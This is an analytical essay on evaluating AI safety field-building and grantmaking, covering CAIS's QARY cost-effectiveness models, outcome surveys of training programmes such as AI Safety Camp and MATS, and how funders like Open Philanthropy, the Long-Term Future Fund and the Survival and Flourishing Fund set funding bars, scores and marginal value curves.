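The Atlas Fellowship was a ten-day programme for high-school students. For undergraduates, CAIS ran a summer course on machine learning safety and paid stipends for safety research. The university group was a composite of expensive, intensive groups at top universities. For professionals, CAIS modelled a prize for detecting trojans, plus a workshop and a social event at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

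The table shows how QARYs per $1 million changed as the modellers added inputs. The "participants only" column uses placeholder values for everything except costs and numbers of people, and the placeholders differ between students and professionals.

| Programme | Cost | Participants only | Plus roles and career prospects | Plus ability and relevance | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship | $9,000,000 | 15 | 39 | 340 | 4.7 |
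| Undergraduate course | $330,000 | 190 | 270 | 1,000 | 19 |
| University group | $350,000 | 520 | 470 | 2,800 | 140 |
| Research stipends | $50,000 | 560 | 2,600 | 18,000 | 340 |
| Trojan detection prize | $65,000 | 1,800 | 690 | 5,500 | 390 |
| Conference workshop | $110,000 | 3,100 | 6,500 | 47,000 | 3,300 |
| Conference social | $5,200 | 34,000 | 77,000 | 394,000 | 29,000 |
| Baseline: one scientist for a year | $500,000 | | | | 170 |
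| Baseline: one PhD student for five years | $250,000 | | | | 35 |

The final step, which accounts for productivity, departures from the field and the time discount, cuts the Atlas figure by a factor of about 70 because its participants were the youngest. It cuts the university group's figure by a factor of only about 20, since some members were already doing PhDs. Atlas also cost far more per participant than the others. The undergraduate course scored low mainly because CAIS thought it barely changed what students went on to study.

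The professional programmes did well largely because they were cheap. The social event cost about $15 per participant, the workshop $200 and the prize $300. The social event and the workshop also attracted many professors, each of whom counts as ten scientists.

Readers asked how the baseline scientist could produce 84 QARYs in a year. CAIS assumed that the scientist has ten times the average ability and works on trojans, a topic with ten times the standard relevance. Multiplying these gives 100 QARYs, which discounting and productivity reduce to 84. The baseline PhD student has the same ability and relevance multipliers but a tenth of the scientist's weight and about half the productivity, and produces 8.7 QARYs over five years.

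Extra money would probably achieve less per dollar than these averages. In CAIS's model, cutting the workshop's prize money by $75,000 reduces its benefit from 360 QARYs to 250. The last $75,000 therefore adds 110 QARYs, or about 1,500 per $1 million, which is less than half the workshop's average. The social could use even less extra money, because a conference has a limited number of people to invite. CAIS concluded that a funder with a large budget would probably need to run several programmes at once.

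### What drives the results

Relevance has the largest effect on the estimates. CAIS says a programme's estimated impact could differ by a factor of 1,000 between two plausible views of which research matters. For example, the hypothetical prize for work on power-seeking offers $15,000 less than the trojan prize, but its topic is rated ten times as relevant, and its estimated impact is 490 QARYs, compared with 26 for the trojan prize.

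CAIS had no measurements of how the programmes changed participants' research, so it asked organisers what participants had worked on before and afterwards, then adjusted the answers for consistency. For the trojan prize, the model assumes that entrants already spent half their research time on trojans, with a relevance of 10, and half on topics with a relevance of 0.1, for an average of 5.05. After the prize, 2% of their research shifts to trojans, but half of that would have been on trojans anyway, so the average rises to about 5.15. CAIS acknowledged that relying on organisers' answers was a weak method for such an important input and recommended comparing participants' research records with those of a control group.

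One reader checked the code for the social and found that, in the model, the event raised the average relevance of attendees' research by a quarter, from 0.206 to 0.257. The code divided the total gain by 400 attendees, although the model's distribution for attendance had an average of about 312. The final estimate is about half a QARY per attendee, and CAIS counted anyone who stayed for more than five minutes as an attendee. The reader was surprised that a social could have such a large effect.

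Another reader looked for the baseline scientist's tenfold ability and found every ability setting in the code equal to 1. The published baseline of 84 QARYs makes sense only if the tenfold factor is included somewhere. Without it, the baseline would be about 17 QARYs per $1 million. The university group falls slightly short of the published baseline but would exceed this lower one by a factor of eight.

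A third reader asked where the organisers' beliefs came from. CAIS replied that the ranking of the three professional programmes depended little on those beliefs, since the estimated changes in relevance differed by a factor of only about two, while cost per participant differed by a factor of 20 and seniority by a factor of seven. But the factor of two comes from the same beliefs, and the workshop would rank above the social if it changed people's research ten times as much as CAIS assumed.

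The time discount has less effect on rankings, because programmes of the same type produce research at similar times. The exception is the university group, which ranks first among the student programmes at very high discount rates and joint last at very low ones. Moderate changes to wages, fixed costs and job prospects changed the student programmes' results by less than a factor of about three. The social's result was less stable because it had only $2,600 left after fixed costs, so higher wages could use up the whole budget before anybody attended.

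The Atlas Fellowship's main organisers were too busy to give CAIS parameter values, so CAIS made its own guesses and leaned towards optimistic ones. The model also ignored Atlas's aims outside technical safety research. Atlas's last place is therefore weak evidence about the fellowship as a whole, but fairly strong evidence that $9 million was a lot to pay for future researchers.

### The cost of a new researcher

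Evaluators can also count the people who enter the field. AI Safety Camp puts newcomers in project teams with a research mentor. Arb Research's 2024 *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* followed 101 participants from three online camps. Of these, 21 had published nothing on AI before the camp but did so afterwards, not counting their camp project. Arb then removed people with earlier research experience in AI or related fields, which left eight who had plausibly changed careers because of the camp.

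Arb estimated that 5% to 10% of participants become new researchers. With 100 participants and a total cost of $60,000 to $300,000, each new researcher costs between $6,000 and $60,000, with middle estimates of $12,000 and $30,000. Arb compared this with the cost of supporting an existing safety researcher for a year, which it put at about $80,000 based on the Long-Term Future Fund's grants.

The camp's organisers commissioned the assessment, and two of Arb's directors had attended the camp. The assessment's survey is also consistent with a much lower rate. Four of the 24 respondents called the camp pivotal. If the camp changed nobody else's career, the rate is four in 249, or 1.6%, and each new researcher costs about $38,000 to $190,000.

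In the comments, one of the assessment's investigators compared the camp with the CAIS models. If each new researcher costs $30,000 and produces 10 QARYs, the camp produces 333 QARYs per $1 million. He thought this was similar to CAIS's figure for its undergraduate course, but that figure was 19. The closest CAIS figure is 340, for the research stipends.

Someone familiar with the CAIS models replied that 10 QARYs was too many. At a 20% annual discount, even an endless career at the standard weights is worth only 1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … = 5 QARYs. Engineers would also count for much less than scientists. The table applies these corrections one at a time, then assumes an early date for transformative AI.

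| Assumption added | QARYs per new researcher | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years of research at full value | 10 | 333 |
| Each later year worth 20% less | 4.5 | about 150 |
| Only half become scientists, and the rest count for nothing | 2.2 | about 75 |
| Research starts after three years | 1.1 | about 38 |
| Transformative AI arrives in five years and ends the value of further research | 0.5 | about 15 |

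If transformative AI arrives within three years, the figure is zero. The last row may partly double-count short timelines, since CAIS gave them as one reason for a high discount rate. Without the discount, two years of research before AI arrives would give about 33 QARYs per $1 million.

The estimates of 15 QARYs per $1 million for a camp and 170 for CAIS's baseline scientist aren't comparable until they use the same weights. The camp's researchers have average ability and work on topics of standard relevance, while the baseline scientist's figure is multiplied by 100 for ability and relevance. Without that multiplier, $1 million spent on scientists' salaries would buy fewer than two QARYs.

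The value of a new researcher also depends on who pays for the rest of their career. Arb points out that if a government or company hires them, the funder gets their later research for free. If the same funder has to pay their salary, they compete with existing projects for funding, and training more people achieves little when the field lacks money.

### Evaluations since 2023

The CAIS figures describe programmes and prices from three years ago. *Field Building Projects* still lists workshops, competitions and social events among CAIS's work. Newer evaluations of training programmes mostly count jobs and publications instead of QARYs.

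MATS, a fellowship that places new researchers with established mentors, has published more data than most programmes. It had trained 446 fellows by early 2026, and it reports that about 80% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security and about 10% have co-founded a start-up in the field. For summer 2026, MATS gave each fellow a $15,000 stipend, a $12,000 computing budget, and housing, meals and travel. The stipend and computing budget alone total $27,000, about as much as AI Safety Camp spends to produce a new researcher on Arb's higher middle estimate.

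An analysis of a 2025 alumni survey with 123 respondents found even higher employment in AI safety, between 83% and 100% in each recent cohort. MATS treats such results as an upper bound, because successful alumni are more likely to reply. In the most recent cohort, the analysis counts 94% as working at an AI safety organisation and 100% at a frontier lab, so the categories must overlap heavily. The text ranks connections and a stronger résumé above skills as the main benefits, but the table of answers lists skills first, with 32 mentions.

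None of this shows what alumni would have done without the programme. In an earlier MATS survey, 78% of respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without it. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) notes that only 46% of alumni answered, and that 30% said they would have taken part without any stipend. People that motivated may well have gone into safety research anyway.

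Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist, audited 17 training programmes and found that none had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other control group. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims, and only one gave a full cost per outcome. BlueDot Impact, which has raised $35 million, reports that 25% of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months but does not define the term. Kairos raised $50 million on the basis of what it called a shallow retrospective, which covered about 80 people. AI Safety Camp, one of the least-funded programmes, was the only one to commission an outside assessment and publish it in full.

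Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, replied that well-funded programmes had little reason to commission such assessments, and that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS in detail without publishing the results. He said the programme mainly aims to speed up careers and deliberately picks the strongest applicants. Speeding up a career is worth fewer QARYs than bringing in a new researcher. At a 20% discount, a long career is worth 5 QARYs if it starts now and 4 if it starts next year, so starting a researcher a year early is worth 1 QARY, a fifth as much as adding one.

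Another programme, ML4Good, responded to the audit by publishing its own assessment with a response rate and a cost per outcome. The assessment still lacked a comparison group, which ML4Good hopes to add for its next cohort. A staff member doubted that comparing the last applicants admitted with the first ones rejected would measure what matters most, because the best three participants in a group of 15 may achieve more than the other 12 combined. Thomas-Walters answered that the best participants are also the most likely to succeed without the programme.

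Even a good comparison group would not account for whom the employer would otherwise have hired. If a safety organisation hires a MATS graduate instead of somebody 80% as productive, the field gains only 20% of the graduate's output. The CAIS models subtract what the participant would have done otherwise but not what the displaced candidate would have done in the job. At the same 80% figure, this correction alone would lower the AI Safety Camp estimate from 333 QARYs per $1 million to 67. The correction may be even larger now that junior researchers are plentiful. Weronika Żurek, whose review of the field Thomas-Walters cites, estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish research programmes in 2026, while the field is short of senior mentors, experienced managers and grantmakers.

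Several programmes can also claim credit for the same person. Of the 647 alumni in the dataset behind *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, 139 (21.5%) had done more than one fellowship.

Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team gave away over $150 million in 2025. In 2023 it asked 329 people doing, or likely to do, important work on catastrophic risks what had most influenced their careers. A grantmaker on the team reports in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026) that 60% named a programme the team funded among their top four influences. University groups were mentioned most often, 82 times. The Atlas Fellowship and MATS, both quite new at the time, were mentioned six times each.

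This roughly agrees with CAIS's ranking of university groups above Atlas, but the survey didn't divide mentions by cost, and it left out everyone who attended a programme and then did something else. The grantmaker believes that many people now joining large research and policy organisations would do more good through field-building, but admits having no rigorous way to compare the two. Field-building can also backfire, for example by misrepresenting the ideas to a wide audience or giving influence to people who later do harm.

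### From research time to risk

A QARY measures research effort, weighted by someone's judgement of how valuable the topic is. To convert QARYs into a change in risk, a modeller would have to estimate how much of the research works, whether AI companies use it, and whether it also helps them build more powerful systems.

Suppose a programme produces 100 QARYs. If a fifth of the research leads to methods that work, and companies adopt half of those, 10 QARYs' worth affects real systems. Suppose also that 5 QARYs' worth speeds up AI development, and each of these does as much harm as an adopted one does good. The net benefit is then 5. If 15 QARYs' worth speeds up development instead, the programme has made a catastrophe more likely, although it still scores 100 QARYs.

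Evaluators have mostly avoided these judgements. Arb counted publications without assessing their quality, because it is often unclear how much a piece of work advances safety or AI capabilities, and because the alignment problem may have no solution. A commenter on Thomas-Walters's audit noted that experts seriously disagree about whether reinforcement learning from human feedback, a well-known method of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, has been good or bad for safety. The CAIS models could represent harmful research with a negative relevance weight, but the lowest weight in their published examples is zero.

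Adoption may now be the scarcer input. Hernandez (2026), in *What I learnt co-leading an AI Safety bootcamp*, argues that the bottleneck is political will and market incentives. She helped teach 19 senior lawyers and risk managers from 12 jurisdictions how frontier AI systems work and where companies' safety claims break down, in the hope that they would write stricter contracts and question suppliers more closely. If she is right about the bottleneck, the five-day course could do more than many research fellowships, but it would produce no QARYs. CAIS suggested setting an exchange rate between QARYs and other kinds of benefit, but that would require the judgement about effects on risk that the unit was designed to avoid.

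The 2023 models also assume that research takes human time. AI systems now do some of that research and some of the work of running a fellowship. For its summer 2026 cohort, MATS had a language model screen about 2,200 applicants and used model-graded scores to choose roughly 600 for the final stage. CAIS's weight of 0.1 for engineers is too high if AI agents can do most of what a junior engineer does, and too low if one engineer can direct dozens of agents. CAIS compared its programmes only with the cost of paying a scientist or a PhD student. A funder today should also compare them with the cost of having AI systems do the same research, since that labour is available now and a new student may need years of training.

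## How grantmakers use scores, funding bars and marginal value curves

A grantmaker with several hundred applications must decide on each one, usually without a model like the ones CAIS commissioned. The main AI safety funders rate applications more roughly, by scoring them, ranking them against past grants or drawing marginal value curves. They then fund the best ones down to a cut-off. If the cut-off rises, the same application could pass one year and fail the next.

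### How a funding bar works

Suppose a funder has five applications and has estimated how much good each would do per $1 million, in arbitrary units.

| Grant | Cost | Good per $1 million | Total cost so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $2 million | 10 | $2 million |
| B | $1 million | 8 | $3 million |
| C | $3 million | 5 | $6 million |
| D | $2 million | 4 | $8 million |
| E | $4 million | 2 | $12 million |

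With $8 million, the funder can pay for grants A to D, and its bar is 4. With $3 million, it can pay only for A and B, and the bar rises to 8. Grants C and D now fall below the bar, although they are as good as before. The funder has lost 62.5% of its money but only 45% of the good it would have done (28 units instead of 51), because it drops the weakest grants first.

Future applications can also raise the bar. Suppose the funder has $8 million, expects no new money, and thinks that next year's applications will include $5 million of grants worth 6 units per $1 million. It should fund A and B now and keep the rest for next year, because next year's grants will do more good than C or D. This raises the bar to 6, although the budget is unchanged.

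### Estimating the last dollar

For a funder that plans to give away a fortune over several decades, the bar depends on the least cost-effective grant it will ever make. If a grant today would do less good per dollar than that one, the funder should save the money.

Ajeya Cotra, then a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, worked on this problem for catastrophic risk. In *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*, a 2021 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, she said her research helped decide how much money should go to each of several broad moral outlooks. She also gave a figure of about $200 trillion per world saved, or $20 billion per basis point. This is a ratio, since she had in mind spending billions of dollars to save a small fraction of a world.

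Cotra arrived at the figure by estimating what money could achieve, although it looks like a valuation of the world and people have used it as one. She considered research that would speed up the response to new pathogens, a programme that could absorb very large sums. She thought the estimate was conservative and that work on AI risk was more cost-effective.

Open Philanthropy wanted to know whether its catastrophic-risk staff could usefully spend the whole fortune. A cautious estimate is enough to answer that question, but it makes a poor funding bar. At $20 billion per basis point, saving the life of someone alive today costs about $25,000, five times as much as with bed nets. Some readers were puzzled that a funder with such a low bar was rejecting projects that seemed to reduce risk far more cheaply.

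Part of the explanation is that Cotra's figure was a lower bound on how much good the last dollar will do. If the true value is much higher, the bar should be much higher too. The money is also limited. At $20 billion per basis point, even $50 billion would remove only 2.5 basis points of risk, so a funder with plenty of cheaper projects will run out of money long before it has to pay that much.

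### The 2022 pause and the 2023 bar

In November 2022, Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments on AI risk, biosecurity and the growth of effective altruism. It still made some urgent grants that seemed very likely to clear whatever bar it chose next. Holden Karnofsky, one of its co-founders, blamed the fall in the market, particularly in Meta's shares. The funders linked to Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, had also collapsed, and more people were seeking grants. A smaller budget and a longer list of good applications both raise the bar.

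To set a new funding bar, Open Philanthropy ranked nearly all the catastrophic-risk grants it had made over the previous 18 months, along with some made by the FTX funders. Staff ranked one grant above another if they would choose it when they could make only one of the two. They relied on rough estimates and intuition, and sometimes ranked parts of a grant separately, because a project's first $1 million can do much more good than its second.

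Staff then divided the list into tiers and calculated the cost of funding everything down to each tier. They compared these totals with the amount they could spend each year if the money had to last 20 to 50 years. The choice between 20 and 50 years makes less difference than it seems, because with a 5% return, a funder can spend about 8% of its starting capital every year for 20 years, or about 5.5% every year for 50.

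Open Philanthropy decided to fund everything in tier 4 or better. It would also fund tier 5 grants under some conditions, for example if they took little time to investigate. By value, about 40% of its own grants from the previous 18 months would have reached tier 4, and about 70% tier 5. Karnofsky's best guess was that 55% would have been funded under the new rules, which implies that about half the money in tier 5 would have passed.

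He did not think the other 45% had been bad grants. He expected total spending to stay level or rise despite the higher bar, because so many good projects had lost their other funding.

Karnofsky agreed that the ideal method would be to estimate the value per dollar of every grant, present and future, and fund those with a higher value than the last dollar spent. He had seen several attempts and tried it himself, but none had produced advice he believed enough to act on. Open Philanthropy instead picked a bar that led to a reasonable rate of spending. Spending would have to roughly double from that rate to use up the capital within about 20 years.

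This is a sensible way to avoid running out of money, but it cannot show whether the last grant above the bar is worth making. If every application were poor, a funder using this method would still find a tier of applications that used up its budget.

Outsiders also can't apply the bar, because Open Philanthropy defined it by comparison with grants that its staff knew well. Readers asked for the full list of tiers, and several grantees, including Rethink Priorities, offered to have their own tiers published. Others pointed out that staff had made the list quickly, so a grant could easily be one tier too high or too low, and that people would read it as a judgement of the organisations. Another suggestion was to tell each grantee only its own tier, in private, so it could judge its chances of renewal.

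### The explicit bar in global health

Open Philanthropy's bar for most of its health and wellbeing grants was about $50 per DALY averted. Since it valued a DALY at $100,000, a grant had to produce benefits worth about 2,000 times its cost. It valued a doubling of income at $50,000, so a 1% rise for a year was worth roughly $500. A grant could therefore also meet the bar by raising the incomes of at least four people by 1% for a year for every $1 spent.

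Unlike a tier, the bar also gave staff a maximum price for each project. If a project would avert 1,000 DALYs, its benefits were worth $100 million, and dividing by 2,000 gives a maximum of $50,000. Staff could reject a request for $80,000, or ask whether the applicant could do the same work for less.

Cotra said in her interview that the staff working on near-term causes used quantitative estimates far more than their colleagues in catastrophic risk. The near-term staff could compare hundreds of possible causes by the number of lives improved per dollar. The catastrophic-risk staff had chosen problems that perhaps ten people in the world were working on, and spent most of their effort persuading others that they deserved any attention.

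A loss of money also affects the two portfolios differently. Open Philanthropy's assets fell by half over this period and then recovered half the loss. It concluded that the decline should reduce health spending more than catastrophic-risk spending, because it thought health grants were more tightly clustered around the bar. If nearly every health grant is between 1 and 1.2 times as good as the bar, raising the bar by 20% rules out nearly all of them. The funder loses little, though, because it can spend the saved money later on grants that are almost as good. If catastrophic-risk grants range from 1 to 100 times the bar, the same increase rules out only a few, and postponing the best ones would be a serious loss.

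### Coefficient Giving's bar since 2025

Since changing its name, Coefficient Giving has described its approach to the funding bar without giving a figure for AI. In its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger wrote that it had historically tried to equalise marginal returns, which means moving money to the fund where the next dollar would do more good until returns are equal across funds. He now wanted staff to spend less time on such comparisons, because nearly every fund had a larger budget and many of the best grants had been far above the bar. For those grants, the hard part was finding a founder or helping to start an organisation, and the funding decision was easy once there was something to fund.

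Berger also saw an advantage in the old approach of backing anything above the funding bar. The funder doesn't need a grand strategy of its own and can defer to grantees who know their field better, whereas a funder that designs organisations itself may start treating grantees as subcontractors.

According to his letter, the technical AI safety team gave $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025. In March 2026, he warned that AI giving might not grow dramatically that year because creating new organisations takes a lot of staff time. By the autumn, Coefficient Giving expected to give about three times as much to AI safety, security and field-building as in 2025. It had approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, and had made most of its catastrophic-risk grants over $20 million within the year. Its president, Emily Oehlsen, still expected to turn down many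 proposals, "even good ones".

Such growth could mean that the bar has fallen, that better projects have appeared, or that staff have found bigger uses for money at organisations already far above the bar. Without a published figure for the bar, outsiders cannot tell these explanations apart.

Oehlsen says staff time is now the main limit on the organisation's impact. Coefficient Giving's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* describes the same problem across the field, where dozens of philanthropists hope to give tens of billions of dollars but very few people can vet projects for them.

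When time is scarcer than money, a funder shouldn't rank grants only by good per dollar. Suppose a grantmaker has 100 hours left this year. She could spend them assessing either one $20 million grant that is 1.2 times as good per dollar as the funding bar, or five $100,000 grants that are each 5 times as good. Compared with spending the same money at the bar, the large grant adds the equivalent of $4 million, and the five small ones together add $2 million. The large grant is the better use of her time, although it ranks last by cost-effectiveness. Small projects can therefore struggle to get funding even when large funders have more money than ever, unless somebody else is willing to assess them.

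### Scores at the Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund specialised in such projects. In the year to March 2023, it approved 263 of 878 applications, with an average grant of about $34,600. One fund manager assessed each application and scored it from −5 to +5, and others could add their own scores. The fund approved applications whose average score was above a threshold. The threshold was 2.0 until November 2022 and 2.5 until July 2023. A shortage of donations and an increase in good applications then pushed it to 2.9.

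The Long-Term Future Fund wanted to show donors what their money would buy, so it ranked six months of applications by score and added up their costs, starting with the highest-scoring. Staff then invented grants that resembled the real ones at each level of funding.

| Money available for six months | Threshold | Example of a grant the extra money would reach |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | Far above 2.9 | $55,000 for a computer science PhD graduate to study how advanced AI models fail |
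| $1 million | Above 2.9 | $120,000 for a machine learning PhD graduate to develop a new approach to interpretability |
| $5 million | 2.5 | $15,000 to translate a series of blog posts about the importance of this century into Spanish |
| $7.5 million | 2.0 | $58,000 for a communications firm to train staff at organisations focused on the long-term future |
| $10 million | Below 2.0 | $2,000 for a student to present a paper that fund managers don't find particularly impactful |

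In August 2023, another dollar to the fund would have paid for a project somewhere between the second and third rows. A donor who looks at the fund's best past grants would expect something more like the first row. One common type of applicant near the bar was a recent graduate of a leading university who wanted to spend several months on research that a mentor liked and the fund managers did not. The typical application of this kind would have passed before November 2022 and narrowly failed afterwards.

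The fund chose not to save money from one year to the next, partly because its donors could invest better than it could. Changes in donations therefore directly affected its funding threshold. An application with an average score of 2.6 would have been funded in June 2023 but not in August.

The scores are hard to interpret because fund managers mainly tried to judge how likely an application was to deserve funding, and took less care over cases that were clearly good or clearly bad. The scores could therefore support decisions near the funding threshold, but not an estimate of the fund's total impact.

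Averaging also works against projects that divide opinion. If three managers score an application 5, 5 and −2, its average of 2.67 falls below a threshold of 2.9, while an application that gets 3 from everybody passes. That is a good rule if the third manager has spotted a danger the other two missed, but if he or she merely finds the research uninteresting, the fund may be turning down its best application.

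An applicant near the funding bar could sometimes clear it by accepting less money, and fund managers fairly regularly offered less than applicants asked for. If an applicant does the same work for 20% less, the grant does 25% more good per dollar.

In 2023, Open Philanthropy added $2 for every $1 donors gave to the fund. Donors could count their donation as three times as effective if they thought Open Philanthropy would otherwise waste the $2, but should have ignored the match if they thought it would have used the money equally well elsewhere. The fund told donors to choose their own multiple between one and three, and to give to another organisation if they thought it was better by that multiple.

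A later list from the Long-Term Future Fund, also fictionalised, describes nine grants at or just below the funding threshold. They range from $6,000 for weekend work on making language models more interpretable to $175,000 for three years of a PhD on predicting AI behaviour. Two are for biosecurity, and one would help an expert in international law finish a book on governing AI. The list doesn't identify which ones passed, and a reader complained that this was what he most wanted to know. This matters little to a donor, because more money would fund projects of about this quality either way.

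In the summer of 2026 the fund was still taking applications, but the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* described it as in a transitional period and warned of possible delays. The fund planned to put about $2 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new platform for several funders. Funders on the platform submit a priority order for their money instead of an average score, though they can still use scores to produce that order.

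### Curves in the S-Process

A score of 3 means the same whether an applicant wants $50,000 or $5 million. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's S-Process, evaluators instead draw a curve for each organisation, showing how much good each extra dollar would do as the organisation's funding rises.

Suppose an evaluator has $1 million to allocate between two organisations. She thinks the first dollar to organisation A is worth 10 units and that the value falls steadily to zero at $1 million. For organisation B, it starts at 6 and reaches zero at $1.2 million. If *a* and *b* are the amounts each has received, in millions of dollars, the next dollar is worth:

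A: 10 − 10a

B: 6 − 5b

The algorithm gives each dollar to the organisation where it is worth most. The first $400,000 goes to A, which lowers the value of A's next dollar to 6. After that, B gets two dollars for every one that goes to A, because A's curve falls twice as fast. When the money runs out, A has $600,000 and B has $400,000, and the next dollar would be worth 4 at either. The evaluator's bar is therefore 4, although she never had to choose it. With a budget of $400,000, the bar would have been 6 and B would have received nothing.

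An evaluator gets most of the benefit if her curves are roughly right about where returns diminish, but she does much worse if she has misjudged an organisation altogether. Dividing the $1 million equally would have done only about 1% less good, while giving it all to A would have done 19% less.

Jaan Tallinn, who provides the money, draws similar curves for the evaluators. He might follow one evaluator's advice for the first $1 million and then prefer another's best ideas to the first one's weaker ones. The software can show where the money would go under many different choices of which evaluators to trust. The evaluators discuss the applications and adjust their curves during the round. In 2025, Tallinn could also change the final amounts.

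That year the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $34.33 million, well above its estimate of $10 million to $20 million.

| Source of the recommendation | Evaluators | Expected | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main track | 6 | $6M to $12M | $14.97M |
| Freedom track | 3 | $2M to $4M | $13.99M |
| Fairness track | 3 | $2M to $4M | $1.8M |
| Synthetic average of all evaluators | 12 | no estimate | $3.58M |

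The curves and Tallinn's adjustments resulted in about 86% of the money going to AI and roughly 7.5% to biosecurity. Evaluators on the freedom track directed about $4.7 million each on average, compared with $2.5 million on the main track and $0.6 million on the fairness track. The published totals don't show how much of these differences came from Tallinn's trust in particular evaluators and how much from the shape of their curves.

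The last row comes from a simulated evaluator whose curves are the average of the other evaluators' curves. It favours different projects from the individual evaluators. Suppose three evaluators value the first dollar to organisation A at 12, 0 and 0, and the first dollar to organisation B at 5, 5 and 5. The first evaluator, with a budget of her own, would fund A first, but the simulated evaluator would fund B first because its average values are 4 for A and 5 for B.

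In the 2025 results, FAR AI, a research nonprofit, received $676,000 of its $919,000 from the simulated evaluator and $63,000 from the main track. PIBBSS, another research organisation, received $1,002,000 from the freedom track, $12,000 from the main track and nothing from the simulated evaluator. Under the Long-Term Future Fund's averaging rule, a project like PIBBSS might well have gone unfunded. The case for funding it depends on whether good AI safety research tends to look good to most experts or only to a few, and nobody has good evidence on that.

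The fund made another $9.71 million of its recommendations, or 28%, conditional on donations from others. With a one-to-one pledge of $100,000, for example, the recipient gets the full amount only if it raises another $100,000 elsewhere. Applicants who accepted such terms got a higher evaluation, because the algorithm took account of the outside money. The higher evaluation makes sense if the outside donors would otherwise have spent the money on themselves. But if they would have given it to an equally good charity, the evaluation included a benefit that doesn't exist.

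Some applicants had received quicker "speculation grants" before the round ended. The Secure AI Project had received $520,000 this way, but the full process later recommended only $383,000. Such overshoots totaled just $0.59 million across the round, a small cost for getting money to projects months earlier.

For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund has added rounds on climate change, animal welfare, and human self-enhancement and empowerment, and planned to announce its recommendations in the autumn. Its *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* sets aside $10 million to $20 million for the main track, again with six evaluators. Because the fund chooses themes and budgets in advance, the curves cannot move money reserved for AI to a climate project, however highly the evaluators rate it.

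### When several funders like the same project

A funding bar helps a funder decide whether a project deserves money, but not who should pay when two funders want to support it. In comments on Open Philanthropy's review of 2023, an anonymous grantee described receiving $200,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund while negotiating with Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy then offered what it had been willing to give, minus the $200,000. It broke no promise, and the project still received the amount that Open Philanthropy thought it needed. But the Survival and Flourishing Fund's $200,000 in effect went to whatever Open Philanthropy did with the money it saved.

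If funders routinely reduce their grants in this way, each gains by waiting for the others to commit first. Oliver Habryka, who has served as an evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, described a compromise he had used, in which each funder pays half of what it would have given alone. If one wants the project to have $100,000 and the other wants $150,000, they pay $50,000 and $75,000, and the project gets $125,000.

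Habryka has since built a more formal rule into Lightcone Commons, a platform that adapts the S-Process for any number of funders (*Lightcone Commons*, 2026). Under this rule, the two funders split the first $100,000 in proportion to their total budgets, and the keener one pays the remaining $50,000 alone. If the less keen funder has $3 million to give and the keener one has $1 million, they pay $75,000 and $25,000 of the first $100,000. The keener funder then adds $50,000, so each pays $75,000 in total. Neither gains by waiting, because the platform calculates all the shares at once and recalculates them whenever somebody changes a budget.

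Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million, with recommendations due around 22 October 2026 and further rounds every three months. Tallinn and Moskovitz are among the funders. Evaluators earn 2% of the money given on their advice, which pays them for their time but also rewards them for winning the trust of rich funders. Funders can read the evaluations before committing any money, and Habryka suggests that those who don't already trust an evaluator spend about ten hours reading them.

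No funder on the platform can block another's grant. This protects unusual projects from a cautious majority, but it is risky when a project could do harm. Even if nine of ten evaluators see the danger, the tenth can still recommend the project, and a single funder can pay for it. The Long-Term Future Fund averaged its evaluators' scores, so the other nine scores would also have counted.

### What scores capture and what they hide

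Grantmakers know things about applicants that are hard to put into a model. A Long-Term Future Fund manager said that signs of dedication or exceptional talent would raise her assessment of a borderline applicant, and that evidence of deceit or reckless behaviour would lower it. A modeller could add a parameter for honesty, but the same grantmaker would have to estimate its value.

This sort of judgement matters most for new organisations. Berger recalls that the first grant to what became MATS, $250,000 in 2019, went to a summer programme that some students were running on the side. Its first cohort had five fellows. A modeller at the time would have had almost no data to enter. But Berger chose this example because it turned out well, and a funder that backs many student projects will have some successes even if its judgement is poor.

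A score's main weakness is that it doesn't show the reasons behind it, and a single estimate of risk reduction has the same problem. One fund manager may give a training programme a 3 because it is excellent but AI will probably arrive too soon for it to help much, and another may give it a 3 because it is mediocre but has plenty of time to work. A grantmaker who takes over the file two years later can't tell which score to update when AI forecasts change.

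A model would keep the two judgements separate, but it takes time to build. In 2023 Karnofsky argued against formal estimates partly because staff could do more good by finding and assessing grants than by improving the numbers. That argument is weaker now that an AI system can build a spreadsheet in minutes and test how far each assumption changes the result. Coefficient Giving's staff share AI tools for cost-effectiveness calculations, and Lightcone Commons gives its evaluators a budget for language models. But Karnofsky also said he didn't believe the answers, and that objection still applies because AI can't supply the missing evidence on how much a grant reduces the risk of catastrophe.

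Funders could get much of the benefit by modelling only the applications close to their bar. A better estimate is unlikely to change the decision on a grant that everyone considers excellent or terrible. Evaluators could also write down two or three of the assumptions behind each score, such as when they expect transformative AI and what the applicant would do without the grant. That takes a few minutes and would let somebody else revise the score later.

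### Comparing bars in different causes

Open Philanthropy's two bars can be compared in dollars per basis point of extinction risk averted. Averting one basis point is worth 32 million life-years if only people alive today count. At the health bar of $50 per healthy year, a funder should pay up to $1.6 billion for this. Cotra's last-dollar figure was $20 billion per basis point, 12.5 times the maximum this standard justifies for catastrophic-risk work.

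Counting everyone in the next thousand years raises the value of a basis point to 800 million life-years, and the health bar would then justify paying $40 billion for it. The two figures agree at 400 million life-years, the value when counting only the next 500 years. A funder who accepts both figures is therefore acting as if the future ended in about 2500.

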